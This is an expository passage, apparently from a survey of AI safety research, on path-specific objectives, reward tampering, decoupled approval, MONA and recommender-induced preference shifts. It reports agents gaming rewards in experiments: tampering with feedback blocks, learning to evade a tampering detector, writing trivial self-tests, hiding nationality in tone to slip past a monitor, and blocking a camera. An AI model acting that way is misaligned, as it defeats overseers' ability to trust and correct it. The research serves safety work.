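which is the kind of nested counterfactual used to define a control incentive, except that the agent now maximises it. It comes from the path-specific effect that Judea Pearl defined in 2001. To calculate this effect, one switches from the default action to another and lets the change spread only along chosen arrows. The score and the effect differ by a constant, the utility of the default action, so they rank actions in the same order.

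In the causal influence diagram, the method deletes the arrows into the delicate variable Z from the agent's current and later actions and from the robust state. Without the second deletion, the agent could influence the person indirectly, for example by parking a cart across the path so that they stepped into the water. With both sets of arrows deleted, no path leads from the action through Z to the reward, and the graphical test rules out a control incentive. The arrows out of Z remain, so the agent still has to plan around the person.

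These deletions change only the model used to score the actions, so if the agent shoves the person, the person still falls in the river. Carey describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable when it chooses an action.

The protection also depends on how the designer divides the world into variables, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the practical difficulties. Suppose the designer marks the person's position as delicate but records "the path is clear" as a separate robust variable, with its own arrow from the shove. The agent then has an incentive to clear the path, so it shoves the person into the river. Carey and colleagues warned about this problem with proxies.

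### Results in the barging environment

In the experiment, the path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. The short way then earns nothing, even after a shove, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. If there is no penalty for delay, shoving the person and then taking the long way also scores 1, so the two plans tie. A small penalty for each wasted turn breaks the tie, and the agent takes the long way without shoving the person.

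If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. At its next decision, the person is already in the river and the agent's new action can't change that, so the agent scores its options with the person there, and the short way is worth 10. The objective removes the agent's reason to move the person but lets it respond to where they are.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time. Occasionally a random action shoves the person, and the agent then chooses the short route. The researchers judged all the agents by a corrected score that subtracts 11 for a shove, but the agents never received this score.

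| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | shoves, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no errors | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | takes the long way unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last row implies about one shove in every twenty runs, since 11 × 0.048 is roughly the difference between 1.43 and 0.9. After an accident, the corrected score is 10 − 11 = −1 for the short way and 1 − 11 = −10 for the long way, so flexibility has some value here.

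The clumsy agent earns more reward than the careful one. It has no reason to become clumsier, because its objective gives it no credit for moving the person. But a designer who compared the two agents by average reward would wrongly keep the clumsy one. Farquhar and colleagues stress that a low reward is expected when the reward function leaves out something that matters.

### Three ways to estimate the default

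The designer still has to specify where the person would have been. The most principled method is a policy baseline. The designer chooses a policy they trust, simulates what would happen if the agent followed it from the current state, and uses the resulting values of the delicate variable. This requires a good simulation of the whole system, whereas a state baseline requires only a rule for how the delicate variable tends to change by itself. The crudest method, a fixed state, assumes the variable stays as it is.

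The three can lead to different actions. Suppose the person might step aside and the agent must commit to one route. If the agent waited politely, the person would make way 30% of the time, but people on this path generally move off only 5% of the time. With polite waiting as the policy baseline, the short way scores 0.3 × 10 = 3 and beats the long way. With the general 5% rate as the state baseline, the short way scores 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and with a fixed state it scores 0, so in both cases the agent takes the long way.

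A careless choice of default policy can also make the agent useless. If the default is to shove, the agent scores its actions as if the person were already in the river. It then takes the short way without shoving the person and gets stuck behind them.

If the designer fixes the state, the agent's behavior can depend on which moment's value is used. The formal definition uses the value at the time of each decision, although Farquhar and colleagues also suggest the value at the start of the run. An agent that used the starting value throughout would keep taking the long way even after the person had fallen in.

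Whatever the method, the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's current action affects, or the control incentive returns. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual guarantees that learning will converge would no longer apply. An estimate that meets these conditions removes the control incentive even if it is inaccurate. The inaccuracy makes the agent perform worse but doesn't give it a reason to manipulate anyone.

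### Why experiments cannot supply the answer

To find an action's exact score, we would need to know what would happen if the robust part of the world responded to one action and the delicate part to another. No experiment can show this directly, because the agent takes only one action each time.

In one example, a robot can set out early or late, with late as the default. At either time, the wind is equally likely to blow it to the left or right side of the path. The person then moves to the same side, and the robot earns 1 if they end up together. In experiments, the robot therefore earns 1 whenever it sets out. The path-specific score of setting out early combines the side the robot would reach if it left early with the side the person would choose if it left late. This score is 1 if the wind on any given day blows the same way at both times, and 0 if it always reverses between them. An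 experimenter cannot discover which is true by varying the departure time, or even by also placing the robot and the person on chosen sides.

The robot's side of the path is what statisticians call a recanting witness, because it affects the reward both by a route that the objective counts and by a route through the person that the objective ignores. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Pearl that, in a diagram without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains that assuming independent background factors does not make the effect identifiable when there is one. In the general model that Farquhar and colleagues use, the robust state after the first action is a recanting witness, so experiments can identify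 the score only for effects that take a single time step.

A simulator avoids this problem because the designer wrote its equations and controls its random numbers. The designer can run the default action, record what the person does, and then run another action with the same random numbers and the recorded behaviour. Alternatively, the designer can assume that certain variables are independent across the two imagined worlds, which *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) calls cross-world independence. If the early and late winds are independent, the robot's score is ½, but the same experimental data also fit scores of 0 and 1, so the score depends on the assumption. Farquhar and colleagues note that milder assumptions can sometimes put bounds on the answer. Statisticians are still working on the problem, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin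 path-specific effects* (2026) repeats that some of these effects require stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

### Taylor's earlier rule

The rule Jessica Taylor developed from Chris Olah's idea uses the agent's own behaviour as the default. In Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions, d. The rule compares d with an alternative, d′, by drawing the protected variable B as if the agent followed d, then drawing the outcome as if it followed d′ with B held at that value. d is optimal if no alternative gets a higher expected utility than d in this test.

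In Taylor's example, an agent with a shutdown button can shut down at once, press the button and shut down, make 10 paperclips, or destroy the button and make 9. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed. If the button is not pressed, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips it made. If the button is pressed, its utility is 10 if it shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and 0 otherwise.

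No single action passes the test. If the agent shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and with the button held unpressed, making 10 paperclips would have been better. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed, and with the button held pressed, shutting down would have been better. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. Each action then scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 in the test, while destroying the button scores only 4.5. But the agent actually receives a utility of 0 every time, because the button is always in the wrong state for the action it took.

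Farquhar and colleagues avoid this circularity by choosing the default separately from the policy in training. But an agent that ignores its influence on something will still sometimes be badly wrong about what happens next. For example, if the default is to shut down at once, the agent assumes the button won't be pressed, makes 10 paperclips and still gets 0.

An example in the comments on Taylor's post illustrates Arbital's worry about ignored correlations. After a coin flip, the agent makes either a paperclip or a staple, and the button is then pressed only if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 10 only if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 8 only if it is not. An agent that used the coin result could average 9. Taylor's agent always makes paperclips and averages 5, because the coin gives it no information about the imagined press. A policy baseline corrects this if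 the simulation starts from the state the agent has observed, including the coin. A fixed state does not, because it doesn't reflect any sign that the variable is about to change.

### A fourth action

The shove causes all the harm in barging, and it is useful only because it moves the person. Harm can arise differently if we let the agent run past the person, an action the original environment doesn't have. Running past ends the episode and gives a reward of 5 wherever the person stands, but half the time it knocks them into the river.

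The path-specific agent runs, because with the person's position set to "on the path", running scores 5 and the long way scores 1. The agent has no control incentive on the person's position, since running would score 5 even if the person stayed out of the river. But running gives the person a 50% chance of ending up in the river, and they would have been safe if the agent had taken the long way. The agent would run even if doing so always knocked the person in.

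Fining the agent when the person ends up in the river has no effect if the fine is part of the path-specific objective, because the agent would calculate it from the filled-in position, which is never in the river. The designer has to calculate the fine, f, from the person's actual position and subtract it from the path-specific score.

| Objective | Long way | Shove, then short way | Run past |
|---|---|---|---|
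| Reward | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Reward minus the fine | 1 | 10 − f | 5 − f/2 |
| Path-specific score | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Path-specific score minus the fine | 1 | −f | 5 − f/2 |

The path-specific agent stops running past only when 5 − f/2 is less than 1, which requires a fine above 8. An ordinary agent prefers to shove until the fine is above 9. So once the fourth action is available, the path-specific objective hardly reduces the fine the designer needs. And if the variable is subtle, the designer doesn't know what the fine should be, which was the reason for using a path-specific objective.

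Like the fine for trampling flowers, this fine gives the agent a control incentive, in this case to keep people out of the river, including those who want to swim. Carey recommends path-specific objectives when the designer is worried about deliberate manipulation, and penalties when the designer can specify clearly how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any deviation from that.

*MONA* (2025) trains an agent on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of each action, and proves that the agent has no control incentive on states after the one its action immediately produces. In the barging example, the agent would gain nothing from the shove unless the overseer approved of it, because the reward of 10 comes a step later. Running past earns a reward of 5 immediately, so to prevent that, the overseer would have to foresee the danger and disapprove strongly enough to outweigh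 the reward.

Some researchers object to treating this kind of harm as an accident. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which is about systems that change what people want, points out that the standard definition of an incentive to influence classes such influence as a side effect even when optimisation produces it, and proposes a broader, more conservative definition. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a designer who checks only for control incentives would approve the agent that runs past.

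### Stable variables

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that side effects on the variable are unlikely to be bad. They claim that removing the control incentive makes an agent safe with respect to a delicate variable only if the variable is also stable. They compare a variable that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

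They also draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. A website that makes you type out a command before it deletes your files protects you from your own mistakes but not from an intruder. A secret password would protect you from both. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are protected against accidents but not against deliberate interference, because the objectives remove the agent's motive to do harm but don't prevent accidents. In the original barging environment, the person is protected against accidents as long as the agent doesn't act at random, since only a shove can move them, but the fourth action removes that protection.

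One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad outcome is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but showing that it is stable is much harder. A manipulable variable can't be stable under every possible behaviour, because some behaviour can harm it. The designer has to find out whether the agent is likely to behave that way while pursuing its other goals, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as an empirical matter of degree. They cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman suggesting that an agent may systematically influence a variable, even without an incentive to do so, if the variable carries information about the agent's utility.

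Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The assumption fails in their simulated recommender, where users' tastes drift even when the recommendations are random.

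## An agent that could tamper with its reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can. The reward comes from a physical process, usually a program that takes in sensor readings or human ratings and returns a number. An agent that can alter the program, its inputs or the people who give the ratings may get more reward that way than by doing its job. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward tampering. They give the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. They don't expect isolation or encryption to hold against ever more capable agents, so they look for objectives under which an agent gains nothing by tampering.

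The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines the reward for each rock in the goal area, and another determines the reward for each diamond. Each setting is either +1 or −1. The user wants only diamonds, but the settings start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also step on two other squares, each of which flips one setting.

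Suppose the grid has two rocks and one diamond, and the goal has room for all three. With the starting settings, the agent can earn at most 2 per time step, by delivering both rocks. After the user's correction, it can earn at most 1, by delivering only the diamond. If it avoids the user and flips the diamond setting to +1, it can earn 3 by delivering everything, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent tampers.

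### Judging plans by the current reward function

In current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent predicts where each plan leads and scores the whole plan with the reward function it has now. If Θ_t is the reward function in force at time t, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future states S_t, while the modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). The modified agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond setting, because delivering everything would earn 3 under the altered settings but only 2 − 1 = 1 under the current ones, less than the 2 for delivering the rocks alone.

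The result also depends on what the agent assumes about its own later behaviour. Suppose it foresees that, after a correction, it would deliver the diamond and leave the rocks. That future scores −1 under the current settings, so the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. Its objective is indifferent to later reward functions, because it counts only rocks and diamonds. But the agent has a control incentive on those functions, because they determine its later actions and therefore where the rocks end up. Everitt and colleagues call this agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency.

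A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will follow the current reward function forever. Later reward functions then don't affect the score it plans for, so it has no control incentive on them. In the grid, the shortest way to the rocks crosses the user's square. The agent takes it, the user corrects the settings, and the agent gathers diamonds. If the user stood a little off the route, the agent would have no reason to detour to them. The choice between the two designs depends on whether the designer cares more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it.

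The TI-ignoring result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the score depends on the state of the world and not on the reward function. The first assumption fails if others can read the agent's program, because the agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. For a TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

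An agent that treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact, and corrections as evidence about that fact, has a positive reason to seek correction, so it visits the user as soon as possible. But because better evidence helps it score well, it also has a control incentive on the evidence. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

None of this protects the reward function's inputs. If the reward depends on a camera image, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens, and the current reward function will score the pictures as diamonds. Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy, which Everitt and colleagues analyse: calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Taping up a picture doesn't make the agent believe it has delivered a diamond. But the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the function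 scores wrongly.

### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different weakness. Here, a supervisor rates actions, taking their long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest rating. The agent can still corrupt the rating before the learning algorithm receives it. Under decoupled approval, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, the supervisor rates the other, and the algorithm learns only from that rating.

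Suppose working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If a decoupled learner presses the button with probability p, ratings of "work" average 1 + 10p and ratings of "press" average 10p. The average for "work" is 1 higher for any p, because the bonus applies to both equally often.

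Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds the same amount to the rating of every action, and they acknowledge that many real cases violate this assumption. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of "press". If the agent presses with probability p, those ratings average 10p, while ratings of "work" average 1. Training then favours pressing once p exceeds 0.1. Below that it favours working, which fits their suggestion that the method may remain safe if such actions are rare enough.

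They tested the method in a simulated 3D world. The agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

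| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

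The penalty failed even though the detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent trained without the penalty. An agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the blocks and move each a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Rating one action at a time produced much of the improvement, even without decoupling. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but threw one if they came across it on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this opportunistic tampering. However, the approval was unusually good because it came from a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would make more mistakes and would have to judge actions that the agent never carried out.

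### Whether fumbling can corrupt a reward

Both remedies remove a reason to tamper, but the agent can still damage the reward process by accident. Farquhar and colleagues interpret them as special cases of path-specific objectives. Optimising the current reward function holds the reward function at a fixed state, and decoupled approval uses a second draw from the agent's own policy as its baseline. On this view, both are safe only if the reward process is stable, a condition Farquhar and colleagues say earlier work had not acknowledged.

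Stability is plausible here because a designer can keep the reward program away from the agent's ordinary work. Random damage to a program is also more likely to crash it or produce noise than to create a coherent reward for something harmful. In the 3D experiment, which is a rough test of this, an agent trained on true rewards disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain from moving them. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same rate, which suggests that most of its remaining "tampering" was accidental. These accidents did little harm, since the agent still earned 13.7. The blocks were lying about where the agent worked, so an isolated program should be disturbed less often.

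But it is easy to make the grid of rocks and diamonds unstable. Suppose the user has corrected the settings, and both flipping squares lie on the shortest route to the diamond. A TI-ignoring agent walks over them on its way, though it has no motive to flip the settings. Rocks are now worth +1 and diamonds −1, so the agent turns round and gathers rocks, having accidentally acquired a complete and harmful goal.

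Decoupled approval fails in a similar way if ordinary work reverses the sign of the ratings. If this happens on a fraction p of steps, an action that deserves a rating of d receives (1 − 2p)d on average. Once p exceeds one half, training favours the actions the supervisor likes least.

People make this kind of mistake too. In one *MONA* experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a penalty and so rewarded the behaviour they meant to discourage. A reward process is therefore more likely to be stable if an accidental change makes it stop than if it can keep running with the wrong sign.

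### How MONA removes the gain from preparing a hack

Some schemes for earning undeserved reward need preparation. *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, calls a scheme a multi-step reward hack if the high reward requires at least two of its steps and none of them is sufficient alone. Such hacks are hard for a supervisor to catch because an early step may look harmless, or may damage the means of evaluating later ones.

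MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses the action a in state s_i that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + …],

where γ is a discount on later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer expects each step to be useful.

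Suppose a preparatory step gives a reward of −1 and lets the agent get an undeserved reward of 10 at the next step. Without discounting, the preparatory step is worth 9 in ordinary training. Under MONA it is worth −1 plus the overseer's approval, so an agent that could otherwise get 0 learns to take the step only if the approval exceeds 1. The agent has no control incentive on later rewards because, under MONA, they are not utility nodes for the present action. It does have a control incentive on the present approval, which it could raise by misleading the overseer.

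The main experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The two methods differed only in whether rewards from later steps could reinforce earlier steps.

In the programming experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The code's score was the fraction of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement in training. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs per method.

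After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better on those tests. MONA removed the agent's reason to make its own tests easy, but it gave the agent no reason to make them thorough, because ten copies of a trivial test would also have satisfied the model that rated them. So a model that wrote trivial tests out of habit might have kept doing so.

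**Loan applications.** The model summarised an application for a $5,000 loan, then accepted or rejected it based only on that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

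MONA reached roughly this limit in five runs, and ordinary training exceeded it. Both kinds of agent had average monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same facts more negatively for an English applicant or complaining about a missing credit history. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality and kept the correct answer the same, the ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

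**Blocking a camera.** In the third environment, usually a four-by-four grid, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. This increases its total reward if there is time to finish, because the second box adds 1 and the step penalties for a full 50-step episode total only 0.5.

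Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn the trick of blocking the camera. It learned the trick more often as the horizon grew. The researchers derived the approval from a policy that delivered one box, then added noise to imitate a poor overseer. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did well without the trick. If blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. In ten trials with a neural network trained by a standard algorithm, MONA and ordinary training differed in the same way.

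### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the approval was the reward for that decision. The agent learned to sway the copy with the tone of its summaries, so nationality affected decisions again even though the agent was optimising only one step.

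A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and lead the overseer to approve the summary without knowing why. The safest approval is based on whether the action would help the overseer complete the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that the overseer could carry out. In the main experiments, the approval was based on a prediction of how useful the action would be if the agent continued, which permits more plans.

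MONA therefore loses good strategies that the overseer can't understand. The researchers' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Leading players thought it was a blunder, and an overseer would probably have disapproved. The loss can be small if the overseer is good. The researchers prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after each action, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. With perfect approval, it finds an optimal policy. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

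A designer can compromise by letting the agent optimise over several steps, but its performance doesn't always improve with the horizon. In one small example in *MONA*, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short horizon can't guarantee safety either. The first half of a hack may happen to earn a high reward by itself, and the agent can then exploit the opportunity it has created.

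MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot that flatters its user also needs only one step. The designer therefore has to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge and to be tolerable on its own. MONA also does not prevent side effects unless the overseer foresees them, as when the agent in the barging example runs past the person.

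### The goals of a trained model

Control incentives describe the optimal policies for an objective, but a trained network may be far from optimal or may have acquired other goals during training. AI safety researchers call the problem of choosing the right training objective outer alignment, and that of getting the trained model to pursue it inner alignment. Everitt and colleagues say that their analysis of tampering concerns only outer alignment. Carey describes his thesis as conceptual and theoretical, without experiments on AI systems.

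Reversing the penalty in the loan experiment showed how far behaviour can depart from the objective. The researchers now rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still left it out and hid it in the tone instead. They think this was because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it rarely tried the behaviour that would have earned more reward.

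The researchers saw something similar in an auction experiment that they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was certain to value the prize more highly in half of them. Both could have profited by taking turns to win for a penny. The agents tried coordinating, for example by opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal a high valuation and 0.01 to signal a low one, and their rewards rose when they did. Yet they always went back to bidding up to their limits. The trained agents therefore didn't act on an incentive to collude, which the researchers blame on the training set-up.

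How often an agent tampers also depends on its learning algorithm. Uesato and colleagues trained two decoupled Q-learners on the same kind of feedback. One corrected for some actions coming up for rating more often than others, and it tampered in 12% of episodes. The other, without the correction, tampered in 19%. They conclude that a designer can't tell from the feedback alone what an algorithm optimises.

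A model can also do things that its objective gives it no reason to do. *MONA* acknowledges that a model with a "character" of its own may pursue reward hacks that its training didn't encourage. It also cites Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model trained to look one step ahead might still learn to optimise over longer periods. There is some evidence that MONA can remove a bad habit. In the camera environment, an agent that initially always blocked the camera learned to stop. But the agent kept meeting the same situation during training, and the approval favoured delivering one box. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent that never tampers in training could do so in situations that training did not cover.

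To prevent deliberate tampering, the designer has to remove the control incentive on every part of the reward process that the agent can reach, including the sensors and the person giving approval. This is enough only if the process is stable and the trained model has no other motive to interfere. Non-influence would be the wrong requirement. In the grid, the user corrects the settings because the agent steps on the user's square, so if the baseline is standing still, an agent that had to leave the settings as they would have been could never let the user correct them.

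## A recommender whose users' tastes drift

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or posts to show people, usually to get as many clicks as it can. It can get more clicks by learning what its users like, or by changing what they like until they are easier to please. A click counts the same whatever taste led to it, so the recommender is indifferent to its users' tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still perform well by this measure, as long as the person stayed engaged.

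A recommender may change users' tastes because doing so gains it clicks, or as a by-product of showing people things. Removing the control incentive on tastes addresses only the first kind of change, and a well-studied simulation shows how much of the second kind can remain.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a toy news feed with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, which determines how often its members visit, and an interest in each type of article. The simulation repeats four steps:

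1. It draws a user at random, favouring the more loyal types.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, sees the user's type and puts one type of article at the top of the feed.
3. The user clicks on an article according to their interests, and the network adjusts itself to predict such clicks better.
4. The user type's loyalty rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that type of article grows by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales its interests so that their squares add up to 1.

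The change in loyalty represents readers abandoning a site that doesn't suit them. The change in interest represents the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that some drift is therefore built in, and they wanted to know whether changing the training method could make it worse.

The researchers trained 20 networks side by side, each with its own copy of the users. In one condition, the networks learned only from clicks. In the other, the researchers added population-based training, which replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth every 10 steps. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the networks accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and typically a single user type had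 taken over after a few hundred steps.

Better predictions could explain part of this, so they also compared networks with the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less drift below it, which suggests that only fairly strong networks could benefit from changing their users. The pattern held in other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

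### How selection rewards a change in taste

Each network learns only to predict the present click, and its recommendation changes the user's interests only after that click. The network's own training therefore gives it no control incentive on the user's tastes. Population-based training compares the networks later, after some networks' users have become easier to predict. Those networks score better, so it copies them, along with whatever behaviour made their users predictable.

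Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it however long it trained, and revealed if it would. The simulation always contains an incentive to change users. Ordinary training hides it, and adding a second round of selection reveals it, even though success is still measured by accuracy.

They isolated the effect in a game where an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns ½ more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent trained only on its current reward should defect, and without population-based training the agents almost always did. With it, large populations often learned to cooperate, because selection favored agents that had cooperated a round earlier and were now receiving the benefit.

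Shortsighted training can fail even without selection. In 10 of 30 runs with particular starting conditions, a Q-learner that gave no weight to future rewards still cooperated most of the time. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so the rewards from past cooperation usually arrived while it was cooperating again, and it credited them to the current move. A designer who sets the horizon to one step therefore still has to test whether the trained system acts shortsightedly. So does a company that keeps whichever version of its feed gets the most clicks over a month, because choosing versions this way is a slow form of selection.

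### Moving the recommenders around

Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues proposed, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. If a learner influences its users in a way that improves later results, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The first learner then does worse relative to the others, so selection stops favouring it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of agents trained without selection. The main exception was with 10 learners and selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

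The method did not work in the news feed. Combined with population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far users drifted, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. The researchers think it is unsuited to this environment because the copies develop different histories, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

Farquhar and colleagues later reused the simulation and got a somewhat different result. They kept the 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 copies, but had each network make 10 recommendations per step, for speed, and ran 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, because networks that changed users at every step learned slowly. But swapping also stopped the networks from fitting one set of users too closely, so they eventually became more accurate and their users' tastes drifted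 more.

They attribute the weakness of context swapping to two features. A learner returns to the same copy after a fixed number of steps, so swapping reduces its incentive to invest there but doesn't remove it. The copies also drift apart from the start of the run, whereas a good baseline would begin from the users' actual state at each new decision.

### Scoring recommendations on tastes the recommender did not shape

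Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as a delicate variable. This reflects a judgement that a service may try to win loyal users by serving them well but should not try to change what they like. They gave population-based training a path-specific objective, which scores each network as if its recommendations had not affected users' interests.

Suppose two networks recommend sport to the same type of user, who at first clicks on sport 80% of the time. The first network's past recommendations have raised this to 90%, while the second network's users still click 80% of the time. Ordinary selection favours the first network. If the networks are scored on users' original interests, both get 80% and selection favours neither.

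The researchers tried all three kinds of baseline. The fixed state used the interests users had at the start. The policy baseline used the interests they would have developed if recommendations had been uniformly random. For the state baseline, the researchers assumed that each user type's favourite kind of article became slightly more popular at every step.

All three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. The path-specific objective thus worked where context swapping had failed.

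Tastes still drifted, even under a recommender that chose articles at random and so had no objective.

### Why an accurate recommender narrows tastes

The rule in step 4 explains this. Suppose a user has only two interests, sport at 0.8 and politics at 0.6, and these are also the chances of a click, as in the later version of the simulation. The recommender gets the most clicks now by showing sport. Each time it does, the user's interest in sport grows a little and the rescaling shrinks their interest in politics. If it keeps showing sport, interest in sport approaches 1 and interest in politics approaches 0.

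A random recommender shows both topics equally often. The weaker interest gains more from each showing, so the two gradually even out at about 0.71 each. Drift is measured by cosine distance, which is 0 if the interests keep their original proportions and rises as the proportions change. The accurate recommender eventually moves the user by 0.2, and the random one by only 0.01.

| Recommender | Interests at first (sport, politics) | Interests in the end | Drift |
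|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the favourite | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.20 |
| Shows either at random | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.01 |

The recommender in the first row would show sport every time even if it optimised only for the next click. A path-specific score with the original interests filled in would also favour sport every time, since sport was the favourite at the start, so removing the control incentive doesn't change the outcome in this small example. In the full simulation, removing the incentive helped because it stopped selection from favouring networks whose users had become easy to predict, but each network still learned to give users more of what they already liked.

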